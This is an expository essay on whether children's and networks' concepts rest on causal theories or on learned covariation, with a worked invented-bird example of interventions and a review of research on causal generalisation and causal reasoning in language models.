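Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the best-known case for this view in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). They pointed out that a plum and a lawnmower share endlessly many properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kg and being unable to hear well. Similarity can therefore explain why plums belong with peaches only if something has already determined which properties count. Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories did this.

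Some kinds of irrelevant property have little or no effect on how Rumelhart's network groups items. A property that is true of everything has no effect, so "weighs less than 10,000 kg" wouldn't change the groups in a world of household objects. A property that varies independently of the others would have little effect.

But the answer breaks down if someone lists nearly the same property many times. "Weighs less than 5 kg", "weighs less than 5.1 kg" and "weighs less than 5.2 kg" covary almost perfectly, and by the √k rule a hundred such properties would form a mode nearly ten times as strong as a single one would. The network would then group things by weight. Rogers and McClelland avoided this by choosing a sensible list of properties. A child's senses and language presumably help select properties too, but covariation alone can't explain where the list comes from.

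A property can also matter more to one concept than to another. In experiments by Medin and Edward Shoben, people thought a straight banana was still a fairly good banana but a straight boomerang was a poor boomerang, although both are normally curved. A theory-theorist would say that the curve helps a boomerang fly back, while a banana's curve has little effect on its other properties. A network could learn this difference from examples in which straight throwing sticks failed to return and straight bananas tasted the same as curved ones.

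### Clusters of properties with a cause

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that the properties of a natural kind form a coherent set because some of them help to maintain the others, or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. He called such a set a homeostatic property cluster, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. For instance, a bird's light bones make flight easier, and flight favors light bones in later generations. Frank Keil brought the idea into psychology and proposed that people expect the properties of natural kinds to be connected in this way.

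Boyd's account of the world is compatible with Rogers and McClelland's account of the learner. If causes produce the covariation, a network that learns the covariation will form categories that reflect those causes. The dispute is about whether people also know something about the causes themselves.

Keil's best-known evidence, reported in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), comes from stories about transformed animals. In one, doctors dyed a raccoon's fur black with a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside the animal. Children saw a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk, and had to say what it was. Kindergarten children generally said it was a skunk. Older children increasingly said it was still a raccoon. When the story was about an artefact, such as a coffee pot that someone had made into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it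 had become something else.

A learner that relies on visible properties would struggle to recognize the raccoon, because all of those properties now indicate a skunk. The youngest children answered as we would expect such a learner to. The older children seem to have believed that something the doctors hadn't changed made the animal a raccoon.

### The blicket detector

In *Detecting Blickets* (2000), Alison Gopnik and David Sobel tested whether even younger children categorise by causes. They showed children aged two to four a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks were put on it. The experimenter called one block that set off the machine a "blicket" and asked the child to find another. Children often picked a block that had also set off the machine, even when a different block looked more like the first. They did this less often when the music had accompanied a block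 without the block appearing to cause it.

A later experiment by Gopnik, Sobel and colleagues (2001) controlled how often each block went with the music. In one condition, block A alone set off the machine, block B alone did not, and the two together set it off twice. In the other condition, A alone worked every time, and B alone worked two times out of three. In both conditions, the machine played two of the three times B was on it. Children usually called B a blicket in the second condition but not the first, so they weren't just counting how often B and the music went together.

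Networks that learn from prediction errors also do more than count. Suppose each block has a weight, and the network predicts music by adding the weights of the blocks on the machine. In the first condition, a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B fits every trial exactly, and gradient descent will find these weights. In the second condition, B's weight settles at around two-thirds. The network therefore makes the same distinction as the children.

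A harder test is to show A and B setting off the machine together, and then A setting it off alone. Four-year-olds who saw this became less likely to call B a blicket, although they had learned nothing new about B directly (Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik, 2004). In the simple network, the weights for A and B might both reach 0.5 after the first event. The second event raises A's weight to 1 but doesn't change B's, because B's input is inactive. If the network then goes over the two events again, it predicts 1.5 for the pair, which is too high, and correcting the error lowers both weights. B's weight falls to 0.25, then to 0.125 on the next pass, and eventually to nearly zero.

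In *Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities* (2007), McClelland and Richard Thompson built a more elaborate connectionist model that reproduced several findings of this kind without any mechanism specific to causal reasoning. The blicket experiments are therefore weaker evidence for theory-theory than they first seemed.

These experiments also make causes unusually easy to learn. The experimenter chose which block to put on the machine, so nothing else was likely to explain why the block and the music occurred together. Under those conditions, covariation is good evidence of causation.

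### What Rogers and McClelland simulated and what they proposed

Rogers and McClelland accept that causal properties are important to people's concepts. They explain this by saying that such properties tend to covary coherently with many others. For example, wings cause flight, and flight goes with properties such as nesting in trees and escaping from cats. All of these properties therefore come to strongly influence the network's representations, without the network having to represent wings as the cause.

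The simulation in which coherent and scattered properties were equally frequent supports this mechanism. Its properties were arbitrary letters, so none caused any others. It therefore showed that a property can become important without being a cause, which is why it counts as an alternative to theory-theory, but it couldn't show that people's sense of importance comes only from covariation.

To deal with cases like the raccoon, Rogers and McClelland proposed that people also learn how events unfold. In their example, a child watches a cat approach a robin on a branch and has some expectation, perhaps a vague one, about what the robin will do. They suggest that when the robin flies away, the difference between the expectation and the event adjusts the connections, just as an error on "has wings" does in the simulations.

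A network needs some memory to learn from longer sequences. A recurrent network, for example, uses its hidden activity at one moment as part of its input at the next, so it could represent a striped animal differently depending on whether it had just received a description of an operation. Children learn early that a person in a costume is the same person, and that a haircut doesn't change what a dog eats. A network with similar experience might predict that a raccoon with a painted stripe would still have raccoon babies. It could also learn from other events that turning a coffee pot into a bird feeder does change what the object is for.

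This proposal is reasonable, but the book doesn't test it. It has simulations in its chapters on differentiation, infancy, naming, coherence and reorganisation, but none in the chapter on causal knowledge. McClelland and Thompson later simulated the blicket detector. The raccoon case would be harder. Hardly any child has seen an animal surgically altered, so the network would have to generalise from costumes and haircuts to an operation. It might also wrongly learn from caterpillars that changing an animal's appearance changes what it is, since to a young child a caterpillar really does become something else.

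Theory-theory is also incomplete. Rogers and McClelland complain that nobody had described, in terms of mental processes, what a theory is, how memory stores it, or how it constrains learning. Saying that older children have a better theory of raccoons only restates Keil's finding unless someone can explain how the children acquired that theory.

The proposal about events also helps explain why the children said that an echidna could move "because it has feet". Across kinds of animal, eyes would predict movement better than feet, since nearly everything that moves has eyes, while fish and snakes move without feet. But covariation over time favours feet. An animal's feet move when it walks, and a dog with a thorn in its paw limps, whereas a dog with its eyes closed can still get up. A network would need that kind of experience to give the children's answer for the same reasons.

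### The same covariation from different causes

Covariation may not be enough to identify the causes, even when the data on every property are accurate. In an invented species of bird, for example, a bright crest, a high level of a certain hormone, and singing tend to occur together. The table shows how often each combination occurs among 1,000 birds.

| Bright crest | High hormone | Sings | Number of birds |
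|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 405 |
| no | no | no | 405 |
| yes | yes | no | 45 |
| no | no | yes | 45 |
| no | yes | yes | 45 |
| yes | no | no | 45 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 |
| no | yes | no | 5 |

The hormone might be a common cause that brightens the crest and also makes the bird sing:

crest ← hormone → song

Or the causes might form a chain. Birds with bright crests win more fights, winning raises the hormone, and the hormone makes them sing:

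crest → hormone → song

Both arrangements can produce exactly this table. Half the birds start with a high hormone level in one and with a bright crest in the other, and in both, each effect matches its cause 90% of the time. Either way, 82% of the birds with bright crests sing.

Now suppose that a researcher picks birds at random and dyes their crests bright. Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention is "do", which distinguishes setting a property from observing it. If the hormone is a common cause, the dye can't affect it, so

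P(song | do(bright crest)) = 0.5

If the causes form a chain, 90% of the dyed birds end up with a high hormone level. Of these, 90% sing, as do 10% of the rest:

P(song | do(bright crest)) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The table has the same correlations in both worlds, so a network trained on it develops the same modes at the same speed. If the network predicts song from the crest and treats a dyed crest like any other, it will predict 82% in both worlds and be wrong in one. Training it on more undisturbed birds wouldn't correct the error.

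Covariation does rule out some causal arrangements. If the crest and the song were separate causes of the hormone, birds with bright crests would be no more likely to sing than others, which contradicts the table. Computer scientists have used this principle to build methods for discovering causes, but these often leave several arrangements that fit the data equally well.

The order of events can narrow the choice further. In the chain, the crest brightens before the hormone rises, and with a common cause it brightens afterwards. So Rogers and McClelland's proposal would help a network here, but it wouldn't always be enough. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a network that learned only from sequences could predict the storm from the needle. It would need some other experience to learn that pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain.

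The simplest such experience is of interventions. If some of the training birds had dyed crests and the input indicated which ones, the network could learn directly whether dyeing a crest affects singing. It would still be learning covariation, but from data that distinguish the two worlds.

People also seem to give causes more weight than effects, even when the causes covary no more strongly with other features. In *Causal Status as a Determinant of Feature Centrality* (2000), Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues told participants about imaginary animals with three typical features, the first of which caused the second, and the second the third. Participants judged an animal least likely to belong to the category when it lacked the first feature. In the bird example, a learner that relied on covariation would give the most weight to the hormone, which is closely tied to both other properties, and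 would weight the crest and the song equally. Later experiments by Bob Rehder and colleagues found that the preference for original causes depends on the conditions. Ahn's participants also learned about the causes from a description, which a network trained only on lists of features never receives.

### The critics in 2008

Several of the commentaries on Rogers and McClelland's theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* discussed this gap between statistics and understanding. Marcus and Keil complained that the models were underconstrained, which applies well to the painted raccoon. If a network can learn that painting an animal leaves its kind unchanged, it could also learn the opposite from different data, so the theory predicts children's answers only if someone specifies what children experience. Theory-theory has the same problem unless it specifies which theory children hold at each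 age.

Borsboom and Visser object that the networks categorise statistically without grasping meaning. The bird example makes this objection more precise. A statistical learner can, for example, be unable to predict what dyeing the crest would do. This inability can be tested, and a network trained on interventions might not have it. If the objection is that even such a network wouldn't understand birds, it is no longer about causes.

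In *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008), Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum argued for structured models, which represent categories, trees or causal links explicitly and use the rules of probability to infer which structure best explains the data. They suggested that these models could account for many of the same findings as neural networks, and that the two might turn out to be compatible because they describe the mind at different levels.

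An explicit causal structure makes interventions easy to handle. To predict the effect of dyeing a crest, the model deletes any arrow that points to the crest, sets the crest to bright and recalculates the rest. If the hormone is a common cause, this removes its link to the crest, and the prediction drops to 50%. However, someone has to specify what kinds of structure the model should consider, and it couldn't distinguish the two arrangements from the table alone any better than a network could.

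Rogers and McClelland replied that the approaches differ in more than their level of analysis and disagree about the goal of the computation, representations and learning. They also reported new simulations to correct what they considered a misconception, that connectionist models can't in principle learn abstract or relational structure. The simulations answer that claim but leave open how a network would learn to tell an intervention from an observation, which depends more on its training data than on its ability to represent relations.

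### Carey's later account

In her later *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), Susan Carey disagrees with Rogers and McClelland about both the start and the end of conceptual development. She argues that infants begin with some innate conceptual representations, in addition to sensory and perceptual ones, and that development then includes episodes of qualitative change. Rogers and McClelland start their networks with no domain-specific knowledge and argue that if the networks reproduce the findings, innate knowledge of that kind may not be necessary to explain them.

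Carey proposes that qualitative change happens through Quinian bootstrapping, named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A child first learns a set of symbols mainly through their relations to one another, and later works out what they mean. In her main example, counting, many children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know that each word stands for a particular number of things. They learn the meanings of the first few words separately, and eventually notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing.

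She holds that the new system of concepts can be incommensurable with the old one, meaning that the old one can't express it. *Rebooting the bootstrap argument*, a commentary on her book, raises two puzzles about this. The first is that a process that leads from the old concepts to the new ones ought to provide a way to translate between them, in which case they wouldn't be incommensurable. The second is how bootstrapping could distinguish a change in what a word means from a change in what the child believes.

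Rumelhart's network has the same output units throughout training, so we can compare its earlier and later states by the predictions they make about the same properties. Its move from colour groups to plants and animals therefore regroups items using the same set of properties, and isn't an incommensurable change. Researchers dispute whether children ever go further. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, her reply to commentaries, Carey (2011) notes that some critics doubted that conceptual discontinuity exists, while others thought it much more common than she had claimed.

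### Do causal features transfer better?

In machine learning, the usual argument for causal knowledge is that it should still work when conditions change, which would make causes ideal core features. Suppose a model predicts an illness from its causes. If another hospital has older patients or records symptoms differently, the effect of those causes should stay the same, but the link between the illness and its recorded symptoms may change.

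Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they selected the features they judged to have a causal influence on the outcome. They then compared models that used only these features with models that used all the features.

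Models trained on all the features were more accurate than those trained on the causal features in every task, in both the original and new domains. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for the causal models. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

Part of the explanation for this result is that a feature can become less reliable in a new setting and still predict better than the known causes. Suppose an illness's known causes identify it correctly 65% of the time, and a cough identifies it correctly 85% of the time. If the cough's accuracy drops to 75% at a new hospital, it is still the better predictor. A doctor would do better by ignoring it only if its accuracy fell below 65%. On Waterbirds, the background is misleading in the minority groups, so ignoring it improves accuracy there. Nastl and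 Hardt's datasets evidently contained few changes that severe.

This doesn't explain why the causal models' accuracy fell just as much. Perhaps the theoretical guarantee didn't apply. It requires a model to have all the direct causes of the outcome, and the effect of those causes to stay the same in the new domain. Survey data rarely include every cause of a person's income, and the same qualification may raise income more in one region than another. Nastl and Hardt may also have made mistakes in selecting the causes, although their results held when they changed which features counted as causal.

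Something can be a dependable predictor without being a cause. A positive test result, for example, can be the best evidence of an infection in every hospital, even though the infection causes the result.

### When an agent must have learned causes

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a result that seems to favour causal knowledge in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They showed that if an agent chooses well under a large range of interventions on its environment, anyone who observes its choices can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the agent's choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the reconstruction.

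In a simplified version with the birds, an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a bird will sing. We tell it that we will dye the bird's crest bright with probability r, and otherwise give the bird a drug that always silences it. If q is the chance that a bird with a dyed crest sings, the chance of a song is rq. The best strategy is to guess "song" only when rq is more than 0.5. We then raise r from 0 and note the value at which the agent changes its guess.

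If the agent's choice changes at r = 0.61, then q is about 0.5/0.61, or 0.82, and the causes form a chain. If its choice doesn't change until r reaches 1, then q is 0.5 and the hormone is a common cause. We can therefore infer from the agent's choices what it predicts about an intervention, without looking inside it. An agent that had learned only the table would make the same choices in both worlds, so it would fail in one of them.

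The theorem applies to agents that know which intervention occurred and adapt to it. Nastl and Hardt's models made the same predictions in every domain and faced only the changes that happened to be in their data, so the two results don't conflict. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment it is predicting. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, dealt with agents that do change their environment, and showed that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions.

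The two theorems rule out an agent that copes with all these changes while knowing nothing about causes. They do not show how an agent could acquire this knowledge, or that any current network has enough of it.

### Learning to experiment by watching

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues examined how much an agent could learn about causes without intervening during training. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented on a set of variables and then used its findings to reach a goal. The agents chose their own actions only in the test.

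At test time, the agents could intervene, and they faced causal links that had never appeared in their training data. They experimented as the expert had done, found the new links and used them. They could also apply this strategy to new sets of variables. They had learned how to find causal links, since they could not have learned these particular links in advance. Given a new species of bird, such an agent would dye a few crests and listen for any effect.

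In a more complex environment, language explanations helped agents learn such strategies. Explanations even let them generalise correctly from training data in which the possible causes were perfectly confounded. But the explanations had to come from someone who already knew the answer, as in the earlier work.

The text that language models learn from often describes interventions. Recipes, bug reports and accounts of medical trials describe what someone changed and what happened next. A model that learns to predict such text is learning covariation among words, but some of those words describe experiments. The bird table therefore doesn't show that predicting text can't teach a model about causes.

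Early tests separated knowing about causes from inferring them. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified, with up to 97% accuracy, which of two named variables caused the other. The names let a model draw on anything it had read about variables such as altitude and temperature, perhaps including the test itself. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues replaced the names with letters and described only which variables were correlated. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance. Further training raised the scores, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the letters. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date. The comparison is still useful because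 a model may be able to recall a familiar causal relationship, such as altitude's effect on temperature, without being able to infer an unfamiliar one, such as a crest's effect on a song.
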